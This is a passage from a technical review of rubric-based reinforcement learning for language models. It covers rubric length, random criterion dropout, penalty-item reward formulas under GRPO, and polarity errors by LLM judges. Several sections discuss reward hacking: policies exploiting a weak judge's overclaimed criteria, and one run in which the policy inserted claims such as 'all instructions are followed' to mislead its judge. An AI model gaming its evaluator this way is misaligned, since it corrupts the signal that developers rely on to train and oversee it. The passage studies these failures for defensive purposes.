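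It is hard to change only the number of criteria. A shorter rubric with the same coverage needs broader criteria, unless the ones it drops were duplicates. For instance, the word-for-word grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the coverage and reduced the number of verdicts, but made each verdict broader. The table shows what changed in four other training comparisons, including a test of rubric size in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

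| Comparison | Coverage | Reward per criterion | Criteria the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues: essential criteria only | Falls | Rises | Fewer |
| Gunjal and colleagues: importance labels removed | Same | Becomes more even | Same |
| Mei and colleagues: larger rubrics | Probably rises | Falls | More |
| Yang and colleagues: random subset rewarded | Falls at each step | Rises for those kept | Same |

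### Keeping only the essential criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2% on their 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, while one trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. They take this as evidence that richer rubrics lead to better learning.

But the loss could come from the missing content rather than the number of items. HealthBench rewards answers for meeting many specific criteria, so it probably favours a policy trained on a broader list. The gap is also not much larger than the variation between similar runs. A policy trained on similar rubrics to study the value of reference answers scored 35.9% on the same test.

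Removing the importance labels while keeping every criterion raised the score by 1.6 points, to 38.8%. Only the relative weight of the criteria changed, so this result provides no evidence that essential criteria need a larger share of the reward, though the difference could also be due to chance.

Li and colleagues found that training with the stricter criteria RubricHub adds in its last stage raised the HealthBench score from 65.0 to 66.2, and the score on LLMEval-Med, another clinical benchmark, from 75.6 to 79.5. The added criteria were also harder, so the gain may come from their content rather than their number. Li and colleagues' guidelines recommend 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, but their medical and writing rubrics average more than 25.

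### Four sizes of rubric

Mei and colleagues came closer to testing rubric length directly. In their method, a model first searches for facts and common mistakes relevant to a prompt, then turns them into a rubric of atomic criteria. A judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the fraction met. To compare rubric lengths, they trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 1,000 prompts, varying only the settings that control how many criteria the rubric writer produces.

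The table shows all six test scores. The starting model had already learned the search format from example transcripts but had no rubric training.

| Criteria per rubric | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
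| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

The first three tests involve searching for information and using it to write or answer questions. The other three are multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge and reasoning. Mei and colleagues conclude that performance on search tasks improves steadily with broader rubrics, while expert reasoning benefits from compact ones. They suggest that more criteria push the policy to gather more evidence, and that fewer criteria keep the reward focused on sound logic.

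Scores did not change steadily with rubric length. At the second size, 15 to 25 criteria, the ResearchQA score fell to 62.2, almost eight points below the starting model, and then recovered with longer rubrics. The GPQA score also fell, from 57.0 to 52.0, and then rose to 55.5. If length caused these changes, it would have to be harmful at 20 criteria but not at 27. A single bad training run seems more likely.

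Other results in the paper show that scores can change for reasons unrelated to rubric length. Restarting training from the original model with the same rubrics changed GPQA scores by up to 3.0 points and MMLU-Pro scores by up to 2.5. Testing on 100 questions instead of 400 lowered one model's GPQA score from 54.3 to 51.0. The model trained with compact rubrics scored higher than the one trained with the longest rubrics, by 3.0 points on GPQA and 4.2 on each of the other two reasoning tests. Its lead on all three tests is suggestive, but each rubric length had only one training run.

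The smallest rubric size may also be larger than its label, because its six scores are identical to those of a model in the main experiments whose rubrics averaged about ten criteria. Criteria are even harder to count in the rubrics GPT-5 wrote, which average 24.4 by one count in the paper and 11.4 by another. Many of these criteria are steps on a scale. In one example, the lowest step requires one adult breathing rate, and higher steps require ranges, then volumes. A response that meets the top step would usually meet the lower ones too, so five such criteria add much less information than five unrelated ones.

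### Rewarding a random subset

Yang and colleagues kept the written rubric intact but changed which criteria counted. At each training step, their method drops a random fraction $f$ of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. If $b_j$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$\tilde{r}(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_j b_j\,w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j b_j\,w_j}$$

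All responses to a prompt share the same subset so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of judging or change the judge's task.

The aim is to stop the policy from relying on a cheap way to meet one criterion. If dropout treats each criterion independently, a response's lead over its group shrinks on average by the factor $1-f$, which GRPO's rescaling removes. What remains is noise, with variance

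$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,(c_{ij}-\bar{c}_j)^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead their group by one point. The first gains the whole point on one criterion, and the second gains a quarter of a point on each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

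They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, which average about 30 and 27 criteria, respectively. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on benchmarks outside the training data, the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. They tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of overclaimed criteria, which GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected.

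Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The science score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. The next table gives the stronger judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
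|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With 50% dropout, the largest policy's gap between judges narrowed from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science. The share of overclaimed criteria fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The full-rubric reward on the training prompts stayed within a point of the runs without dropout.

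The medical gains may be due to chance. The largest was at 4 billion parameters, where the score rose from 23.2 to 26.2 with dropout, but when the team repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1. That 3.1-point difference between two runs of the same setting is larger than any medical gain in the table. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes, so they are less likely to be due to chance, though each still comes from one run.

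Dropout mainly slows the decline and barely changes the best score. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 31.2%, more than the late average with dropout. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout in that domain. A developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge may therefore gain more from stopping early than from dropout.

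These runs also come close to testing what happens when each prompt gets a random half of its rubric. Six hundred steps cover the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so the policy trained on most prompts once or twice and received reward for only one or two subsets of their criteria. On rubrics of about 30 criteria, this did no clear harm and may have helped. At 60% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score fell to 27.7%, half a point below the run without dropout. Yang and colleagues attribute this to lost coverage, but the difference is too small to establish a minimum rubric length.

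Yazdani and colleagues found the opposite. Their policy lost 2.3 points when they judged a random half of the criteria. One possible reason is that they used GPT-5.5 as the judge. A stronger judge makes fewer errors that the policy can exploit, so hiding criteria may only remove useful information.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout because a requirement disappears only when every criterion that tests it is dropped. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which removes the requirement half the time. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of policy size and subject. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs. In an earlier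 pair of runs, ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher than group dropout.

The team also tried the reverse approach with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. It scored 27.0% on the medical benchmark, below the 28.2% from ordinary training, and had the highest share of overclaimed criteria. Concentrating the reward may help the policy exploit the judge's errors, but this was a single run of a simplified version of the method.

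### Whether more generated criteria help a judge

Long rubrics usually come from language models, and generating more material doesn't make up for poor choices of what to check. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. For each pair, two annotators independently drafted a rubric from the prompt alone. A senior reviewer then kept only the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six yes-or-no items.

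The best rubric-based judges chose the preferred response about 58% of the time when they used rubrics that models wrote for themselves. Human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. Scaling up the model-written rubrics brought sharply diminishing returns, while scaling up human rubrics kept improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models miss the unstated requirements that people care about. For example, a good rubric for a walking tour for elderly visitors includes rest breaks even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

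The benchmark is designed to penalise judges that reward extra material. In many of its pairs, the worse response is at least one and a half times as long as the better one or has more elaborate formatting. A long list of generic criteria could easily favour the worse response. The experiment tests only judging, but in training, criteria that favoured such responses would reward the policy for producing them.

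*Rubricon* also used these pairs, leaving out comparisons in which the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. Rubrics averaging 7.2 criteria retained 62% of the comparisons, while four methods averaging about 20 criteria retained between 46% and 59%. This is partly because each criterion counts for more in a shorter rubric. With seven equally weighted criteria, one differing verdict separates the scores by 0.14, which is enough to pass the threshold, whereas with 20 it takes three. A fixed threshold therefore favours short rubrics, but GRPO has no such threshold because it rescales the differences within each group.

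### What a longer list does to the judge

A judge might make more mistakes grading 30 criteria in one call than grading seven, but none of these studies tested this by grading the same responses with lists of different lengths. The figures from Yang and colleagues do show that a weak judge can be unreliable even with short lists. Their ResearchQA rubrics averaged only 7.4 criteria, yet GPT-4o-mini overclaimed 37.3% of criteria for the policy trained without dropout. On HealthBench-Hard, which averaged 11.9 criteria, it overclaimed 40.4%, but the two datasets also cover different subjects, so the small increase can't be attributed to list length.

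If the judge does become less accurate as the list gets longer, errors could account for considerably more of the variance in scores. With independent criteria and random errors, adding criteria shrinks the variance from real differences and the variance from errors by the same factor, so length alone doesn't change the share due to errors. In the earlier example with a 70% pass rate, that share would stay at 6% for a list of any length. If a longer list raised the judge's error rate from 1.27% to 5%, the share would grow to 22%.

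Grading criteria in separate calls avoids this risk but costs more, because the judge rereads the response for every criterion. Suppose the prompt and response total 2,000 tokens, each criterion takes 30, and each verdict takes 20. At the prices Yang and colleagues quote for GPT-4o-mini, one call for 30 criteria costs about $0.0008, and 30 separate calls cost about $0.0095, twelve times as much. Going from 7 to 30 criteria roughly doubles the cost with a single call but more than quadruples it with separate calls. Reusing stored computation for the repeated text would narrow the difference.

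Judging can cost little when rubrics are short. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging with Gemini 3 Flash over 50 training steps, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt. That run needed about 12,800 graded responses, so each cost roughly a tenth of a cent. The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average response became a third shorter, whereas answers in the medical runs grew longer.

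Time can be a tighter limit than money. Li and colleagues found that a 235-billion-parameter judge took several times as long as the alternatives, and chose a 120-billion-parameter model that gave similar results. Shortening the rubric would not usually save enough money to pay for a much better judge. In the example above, a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 7 criteria would still cost about eleven times as much as a call to GPT-4o-mini with 30.

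## How penalty items enter the reward

A penalty item describes an error, such as recommending a dangerous dose or inventing a fact. A response that contains the error should get a lower reward, but papers calculate that reward in several ways. Two common formulas usually train the policy identically under GRPO. Other details, such as replacing negative rewards with zero, change what the policy learns.

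### The main conventions

Suppose a rubric's positive criteria are worth $P$ points in total and its penalty items are worth $N$. Response $i$ earns $E_i$ points from the positive criteria and loses $L_i$ points for the errors it commits. The signed sum subtracts the lost points and divides by the positive weights:

$$r_i^{\text{signed}}=\frac{E_i-L_i}{P}$$

A perfect response scores 1 and a blank one scores 0. A response that loses more points than it earns has a negative score, which some developers clip to 0, as Fan and Yoon do in MetaRubric. They write the formula as the weight of all fulfilled requirements minus an offset, and their definitions suggest that the offset is the total weight of the penalty items. If so, the formula reduces to the signed sum.

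Avoidance credit instead gives points for each error the response doesn't commit, and divides by all the weights:

$$r_i^{\text{avoid}}=\frac{E_i+(N-L_i)}{P+N}$$

This formula always gives a reward between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses it as its general formula, but every criterion in its datasets had a positive weight, so its runs never used the penalty part. Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic through wording. They say they phrase their pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and they score each one like any other criterion.

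Mehta and colleagues give penalties a term of their own:

$$r=\frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{req}}}s_c+\frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{bonus}}}s_c-\frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{pen}}}(1-s_c)$$

The three sets contain the required, bonus and penalty criteria, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. The verdict $s_c$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $c$, which for a penalty item means avoiding the error. Every criterion in the ComplexConstraints run was required, so the run didn't test the penalty term. The paper lists asymmetric rewards of this kind as a question for future work.

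A veto cancels credit that the response has earned elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model that answers questions about images.

To compare these conventions, take a rubric whose positive criteria total 10 points and whose single penalty item is worth 4 points. A thorough response earns 8 points but contains the penalized error. A modest response earns 5 without the error, a poor response earns 2 with it, and a blank response earns 0 without it.

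| Response | Points earned | Commits the error | Signed sum | Signed sum, clipped | Avoidance credit | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 8 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Modest | 5 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Poor | 2 | Yes | −0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

If the positive points come from ten equal required criteria, the formula from Mehta and colleagues with $\beta=0.4$ gives the same rewards as the unclipped signed sum.

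### Why two of the scales are equivalent

Avoidance credit seems to pay the policy for saying nothing, since the blank response gets 0.29. With GRPO, this doesn't matter. For any one prompt, $P$ and $N$ are fixed, and rearranging the two formulas gives

$$r_i^{\text{avoid}}=\frac{P}{P+N}\,r_i^{\text{signed}}+\frac{N}{P+N}$$

One scale is therefore an affine transformation of the other, meaning that it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier. If the four responses in the example form a group, their advantages are:

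| Response | Signed sum | Avoidance credit | Signed sum, clipped | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | +0.79 | +0.79 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Modest | +1.14 | +1.14 | +1.21 | +1.73 |
| Poor | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| Blank | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.99 | −0.58 |

A blank response scores higher than another response only if the other response loses more points than it earns. This holds on both of the equivalent scales, so whether the reward favors a blank response depends on the size of the penalties, not on whether the formula subtracts points or withholds them.

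The same argument applies to the formula from Mehta and colleagues. Its penalty term, $-\beta(1-s)$, equals $\beta s-\beta$, and the constant $-\beta$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Under GRPO, punishing a violation therefore has the same effect as rewarding its avoidance, although Mehta and colleagues describe the term as doing only the former. Likewise, a bonus criterion that "adds reward without penalising omission" has the same effect as an ordinary criterion of equal weight.

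Some penalty items target omissions rather than errors in what the response says. Gunjal and colleagues generated medical rubrics with a prompt that asks for pitfalls beginning with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A one-point penalty for not mentioning something has the same effect on the advantages as a one-point reward for mentioning it, so such an item further encourages the policy to add content. Only the "Recommends" pitfalls penalise something the response says. A rubric can therefore contain several items with negative weights and still do little to discourage false or harmful statements.

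Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as Tian and colleagues do, so the equivalence isn't quite exact when the rewards are nearly tied, though this rarely matters.

The choice of scale matters more in the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the multiplier $P/(P+N)$ stays in the advantages. In the example the multiplier is 0.71, so avoidance credit would shrink the advantages by 29%. Advantages for a prompt with no penalty items wouldn't shrink, so switching to avoidance credit would shift training away from the prompts with the heaviest penalties.

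Adding another reward can also break the equivalence. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.08 from the modest response because it breaks a formatting rule. It still scores higher than the thorough response on the signed scale, 0.42 to 0.40, but scores lower with avoidance credit, 0.56 to 0.57, because that scale shrinks the differences between rubric scores but not the formatting penalty. A developer who changes the scale would need to rescale the other rewards too.

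Reward curves aren't comparable across the two scales either. A policy that always returned a blank response would get an average reward of 0.29 on this prompt under avoidance credit and 0 under the signed sum.

### How heavy the penalty is

The penalty's weight relative to the positive criteria matters more than the scale, which usually cancels out. The thorough response earns three points more than the modest one on the positive criteria, so the modest response ranks first only if the penalty is worth more than three points. With a four-point penalty, the advantages are +0.79 for the thorough response and +1.14 for the modest one. With a two-point penalty, they are +1.17 and +0.81, so the policy learns to prefer the thorough response even though the rubric includes a penalty for its error and the judge caught it.

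The weight of a single item can vary considerably in the RaR datasets. The rubric-writing prompt gives essential criteria 5 points and pitfalls −1 or −2. On the bicarbonate question, the pitfall accounts for 20% of the score gap between the safe answer (Response A) and the overdose (Response B) with the printed weights. It accounts for 56% with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, where a pitfall counts 0.9 and an essential criterion 1.0.

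Fan and Yoon give penalties even more weight. They sort criteria into four levels of severity and give contraindications, things a response must not do, a larger base weight than must-have content. MetaRubric also adjusts the weights between training stages, increasing them for groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. In one illustration, a criterion for using a study's evidence falls from 6 points to 5, while a penalty for overstating the findings rises from 6 to 8. Limits on each adjustment preserve the order of severity, so a frequent minor fault can't outweigh a dangerous one.

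The formula from Mehta and colleagues averages over the penalty items, so the weight of each penalty also depends on how many there are. With 20 required criteria and $\beta=1$, violating the only penalty item cancels the credit from all 20. With five penalty items, each violation cancels the credit from four required criteria, and with 20 it cancels the credit from one. Adding penalties for rare mistakes would therefore weaken the penalty for the most serious mistake, unless $\beta$ also increased. In a signed sum with fixed weights, adding an item doesn't change how much the other errors subtract from the reward.

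### What clipping removes

The signed sum never exceeds 1, so clipping affects only responses that lose more points than they earn. In the example, clipping raises the poor response from −0.20 to 0, where it ties with the blank one. Their advantages change from −1.31 (poor) and −0.61 (blank) to −0.99 for both, so GRPO no longer penalizes the poor response more than the blank one.

Clipping also removes the incentive to improve a response whose total is well below zero. Suppose a response earns 2 points and contains two errors penalized 4 points each, for a total of −6. Correcting one error raises the total to −2, but the clipped reward stays at 0. Adding another error wouldn't lower the reward either. If every response in a group totals below zero, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is most likely early in training, or with rubrics that have heavy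 penalties and few easy positive criteria.

However, without clipping, a policy that often makes serious mistakes on a hard prompt scores higher by leaving the answer blank, so training may push it towards saying very little. Clipping the reward at zero removes this incentive because a flawed attempt then scores no lower than a blank response. This is useful for a creative writing prompt, where a flawed attempt is probably better than nothing, but not for a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could be lethal.

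Avoidance credit can't fall below zero, so it needs no clipping. With it, the poor response scores 0.14 and the blank one 0.29, which preserves their order. A developer can therefore keep rewards between 0 and 1 without losing any information about the worst responses.

### Vetoes

Under a veto, the number of points a response loses for an error depends on how many it has earned. In the example, the thorough response loses 8 points and the poor response loses 2. Adding correct material can't make up for the error, whereas it can in a weighted sum. A veto is equivalent to a clipped signed sum in which each penalty is at least as large as all the positive weights together. ProRubric's failure clauses apply a similar rule within one dimension of the rubric.

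Tian and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, and trained it on 50,248 questions about charts, diagrams, documents and other images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven rubric items per question. Half of the semantic reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the other half is the weighted share of positive criteria met. If $V$ is 1 when the judge confirms that the response has fallen into a pitfall and 0 otherwise, the reward is

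$$R=(1-V)\Big[0.5\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,\frac{\sum_{j}w_j s_j}{\sum_{j}w_j}\Big]$$

where the sums cover only the positive criteria. A separate reward for correct formatting lies outside the veto. Pitfalls still have printed weights of −1 or −2, as in RaR, but the size of the weight makes no difference to the veto. Falling into a one-point pitfall cancels the credit for a correct final answer.

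This makes it very important that each pitfall is accurate. The judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can't detect when a pitfall misdescribes a chart, and a mistaken pitfall could veto correct answers. To guard against technical failures, Tian and colleagues don't treat a pitfall as violated if the call to the judge fails or returns unreadable output. A failed call on a positive criterion, however, can make the response lose credit.

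An ordinary wrong verdict still has a large effect. If the judge wrongly finds the error in the modest response, all four responses in the example score 0 under a veto, and the group contributes nothing to training. Under an unclipped signed sum, the modest response falls to 0.10 but still scores higher than the poor one. If the judge wrongly flags each pitfall 5% of the time, independently, a veto removes all credit from a clean response with two pitfalls in its rubric about 10% of the time.

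A veto can also prevent learning when an error is common. V-Rubrics draws 12 responses per prompt. If each response independently has a 90% chance of containing the error, all 12 contain it in 28% of groups. The veto then gives all of them 0 for both the answer and the rubric, so the policy can't learn from their other differences. An unclipped signed sum subtracts the same penalty from all 12, so the policy can still learn from their differences on the positive criteria.

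The published results don't show whether the veto helps, because Tian and colleagues did not train a version with the rubric but without the veto. On an average of four general and academic benchmarks, the model scored 66.25 when trained only on final answers and 67.74 when trained with the answer and rubric combined into one score. This gain of 1.49 points could come from the positive criteria alone. The model scored 68.04 with a version that computes a separate advantage for each positive criterion and, where possible, applies it only up to the sentence that supports the judge's verdict. The runs also used different batch sizes, and their configuration lists a single random seed.

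Hard gating performed poorly in the study by Lv and colleagues, which gives some reason for caution. Those gates were based on dependencies between criteria rather than on errors, but a wrong verdict has much the same effect in both designs.

MetaRubric uses a milder limit. The judge scores how well evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, and this score caps the rubric reward. With a support score of 0.3, a response that would otherwise earn 0.8 gets at most 0.3, but one that would earn 0.2 loses nothing. Removing both the cap and the evidence checks on individual criteria lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points and the score on a dental X-ray benchmark by 2.59. Each configuration had only one training run, and the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the cap.

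### When the judge reads an item backwards

All these formulas require the judge and the training code to use the same definition of "met". In the signed sum, a penalty item is met when the response commits the error, whereas in RaR and V-Rubrics it is met when the response avoids the error. A polarity error occurs when the judge uses one convention and the code assumes the other, which rewards the policy for making the mistake.

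The two example rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print each include a pitfall with a weight of −1, but the pitfalls are worded in opposite ways. The medical one describes an error and begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The science one describes avoiding an error, since it says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines the solubility of boric acid. If the judge reads both literally, no single rule for converting verdicts into rewards works for both. Subtracting a point when the item is met penalizes science answers that avoid the error, while adding a point rewards medical answers that leave out the warning.

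On the bicarbonate question, if the judge took the printed wording literally and the code gave 0.9 for a met item, the safe answer's score would fall from 0.81 to 0.64 and the overdose's would rise from 0.51 to 0.68. Reversing just this one item out of seven would lead GRPO to give the overdose a higher advantage than the safe answer.

Gunjal and colleagues don't report that this happened. With implicit aggregation, the judge can also infer the intended meaning from the "Pitfall" label. But the prompt for that method has an instruction to give higher scores to responses that satisfy the rubrics, and none on how to treat a pitfall that describes an error.

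Other grading prompts address the problem directly. Li and colleagues instruct the judge to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. In the prompt's example, a user asks whether smoking is good for them, the assistant says no, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict is "not met", because the response was accurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies how errors in rewards affect training, uses nearly the same instruction in a template named after HealthBench.

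*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, adds two safeguards. If a negative criterion also mentions what a good response would do, the prompt instructs the judge to ignore that and check only for the fault. The prompt also states whether the current item is negative, so the judge doesn't have to infer this from the wording.

Published measurements of how often judges still get the polarity wrong are hard to find, but the effect of such errors can be calculated. If a judge reverses a penalty item with the same probability $q$ for every response, this multiplies the average score difference the item makes between responses with and without the error by $1-2q$. With $q=0.25$, the four-point penalty in the example acts on average like a two-point one. The thorough response with the error scores higher on average than the modest one whenever $q$ is above one in eight. If $q$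 is above one half, responses with the error score better on the penalty item, on average, than responses without it.

Judges also make ordinary mistakes, and an item's wording may determine whether these raise or lower the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared five judges with the majority vote of its panel, and all five wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. On medical responses, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were wrong passes and 6.8% were wrong fails. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. These were all positive criteria, so the pattern may not hold for penalties. If it does, a judge that marks items as met too readily will miss errors when the item is worded "avoids a dangerous dose" and will penalize safe responses when it is worded "recommends a dangerous dose". Under a veto, the second wording could cancel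 the credit of many good responses.

The editing test that Mehta and colleagues recommend can catch most polarity errors before training. For penalty items, rubric writers would also need to check the final reward, because the judge can answer correctly while the code applies the wrong sign. Adding the penalized error to an otherwise unchanged response should lower its reward, unless clipping or a veto has already reduced the reward to zero.

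## What penalty items have done in training

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct test of penalty items. They trained one policy on full rubrics and another on the same rubrics without the penalty items, called pitfalls. The rubrics, which o3-mini wrote with access to reference answers, covered about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. Both policies scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts.

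Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to write in advance because the writer has to predict the policy's most common or most damaging mistakes. They think this often takes human intuition and domain expertise, and that pitfalls guessed by a model may be too vague or irrelevant to penalise much. They offer this as one possible explanation and don't report how often the pitfalls lowered a reward.

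Identical scores don't prove that the pitfalls had no effect. Scores from similar runs in the paper differ by more than a point, so a benefit or harm of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Other explanations for the null result

RaR-Medicine has only about one pitfall per prompt, though the number in the ablation's own rubrics may differ. But a single item can matter a great deal when the responses in a group differ on it. Suppose a group contains only the three answers to the bicarbonate question. With the weights from RaR's explicit aggregation, their advantages are:

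| Response | With the pitfall | Without the pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| A (safe dose, with working) | +1.41 | +1.15 |
| B (overdose) | −0.64 | +0.14 |
| C (safe dose, no working) | −0.77 | −1.29 |

Without the pitfall, training would make the overdose slightly more probable. However, the ablation probably used implicit aggregation, as the other rubric runs on these prompts did. In that case, the judge set each pitfall's weight, and those weights may have been small.

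A pitfall also has to describe an error that the policy sometimes makes. If each response has a 1% chance of containing the error, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain it. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. In the other groups, no response makes the error, so the pitfall has no effect on a weighted sum.

Some pitfalls repeat a positive criterion. In the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate medical rubrics, one example pitfall penalises a response for not identifying (B) as the correct answer, and another item rewards it for stating that the answer is (B). Removing such a pitfall reduces the weight of the requirement but doesn't change what the rubric tests. The pitfalls' inconsistent wording could also have weakened their effect if it sometimes led the judge to give credit for the error itself.

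The benchmark may also have been insensitive to the benefit. In the rubric collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analysed, a language model classified 90.2% of 12,956 items as rewarding the presence of something and 8.6% as rewarding its absence. If HealthBench has a similar balance, a policy that learned to make fewer errors would score only slightly higher on it.

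Physician-written rubrics led to slightly lower scores than synthetic ones (34.8% against 35.9%), though the gap is small enough to be chance. If model-written penalties were the main weakness of synthetic rubrics, the physicians' rubrics might have done better. But this is only indirect evidence on whether people would better anticipate what to penalize, because the comparison covers whole rubrics, not penalty items alone.

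### A comparison in which penalties hurt

Li and colleagues compared medical rubrics with and without penalties when they developed RubricHub, and the penalties made the policy worse. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 66.2 on HealthBench after training on positive criteria alone and 63.2 after training with penalties as well. On LLMEval-Med, adding penalties lowered the score from 75.3 to 74.2. They therefore used only positive criteria in their main experiments.

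The size of the LLMEval-Med gap is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 79.5 on this benchmark for what appears to be the same positive-only policy, which would widen the gap from 1.1 points to 5.3. Each setting also seems to have had only one training run.

Li and colleagues blame the judge, which they believe is inaccurate on negative criteria. They cite the HealthBench paper but don't report their own judge's accuracy on such items. The way they generated the penalties may also have contributed. They prompted a model to write 3 to 25 penalties per question, each worth between −1 and −10 points, and showed it the question and a reference answer but none of the policy's responses. Many of the penalties it must write concern omissions, such as a missing component, a missing caution or too little detail. These largely restate positive criteria, so they give the judge more chances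 to make mistakes without testing much that is new. Each penalty also has to begin with a phrase such as "Penalize if", which makes it an instruction rather than a description of the response, so it is less clear what it means for a response to "meet" it.

The paper's general reward formula, which divides the points a response earns by the sum of all weights, could also have caused trouble. If a rubric has 10 positive points and 12 penalty points, the divisor is −2. A response that earns 8 points without errors then scores −4, and one that earns 2 without errors scores −1, so training would favour the worse response. Li and colleagues don't say whether they changed the formula for the run with penalties. The modest drop in scores suggests that such reversals were rare, if they happened at all.

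### Writing penalties after reading the outputs

A developer can also wait until the policy starts making an error and then write a criterion against it. Chen and colleagues call rubrics built from past failures "error-inductive". The writer doesn't have to guess which errors will occur, but the policy has already received some reward for them before the criterion is written.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *AdvancedIF* that early in their experiments on following instructions, the policy began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. In response, the team added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no final sentence cut off.

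He and colleagues report that these criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. When they removed the criteria, the policy tended to produce artifacts or overlong responses that misled the judge. They don't report how often this happened or how much the criteria changed benchmark scores. They had also trained their judge to agree better with human experts, and found that this made it harder to exploit.

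The all-or-nothing reward in these runs fell to 0 if a response failed either criterion. With a fractional reward and eight other criteria, a response that failed only the self-praise criterion would still get 0.9. This may be one reason why the all-or-nothing reward did better when He and colleagues compared the two, averaging 58.1% on AdvancedIF against 53.6% for the fractional reward. However, the benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours a policy trained on the same standard. The fractional reward also did eight points better on one of the three task categories.

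Yang and colleagues object that writing negative criteria for known failures takes extra work. Two generic criteria take very little, but someone has to notice each new failure, and a policy can develop many in one run.

### Penalties that change during training

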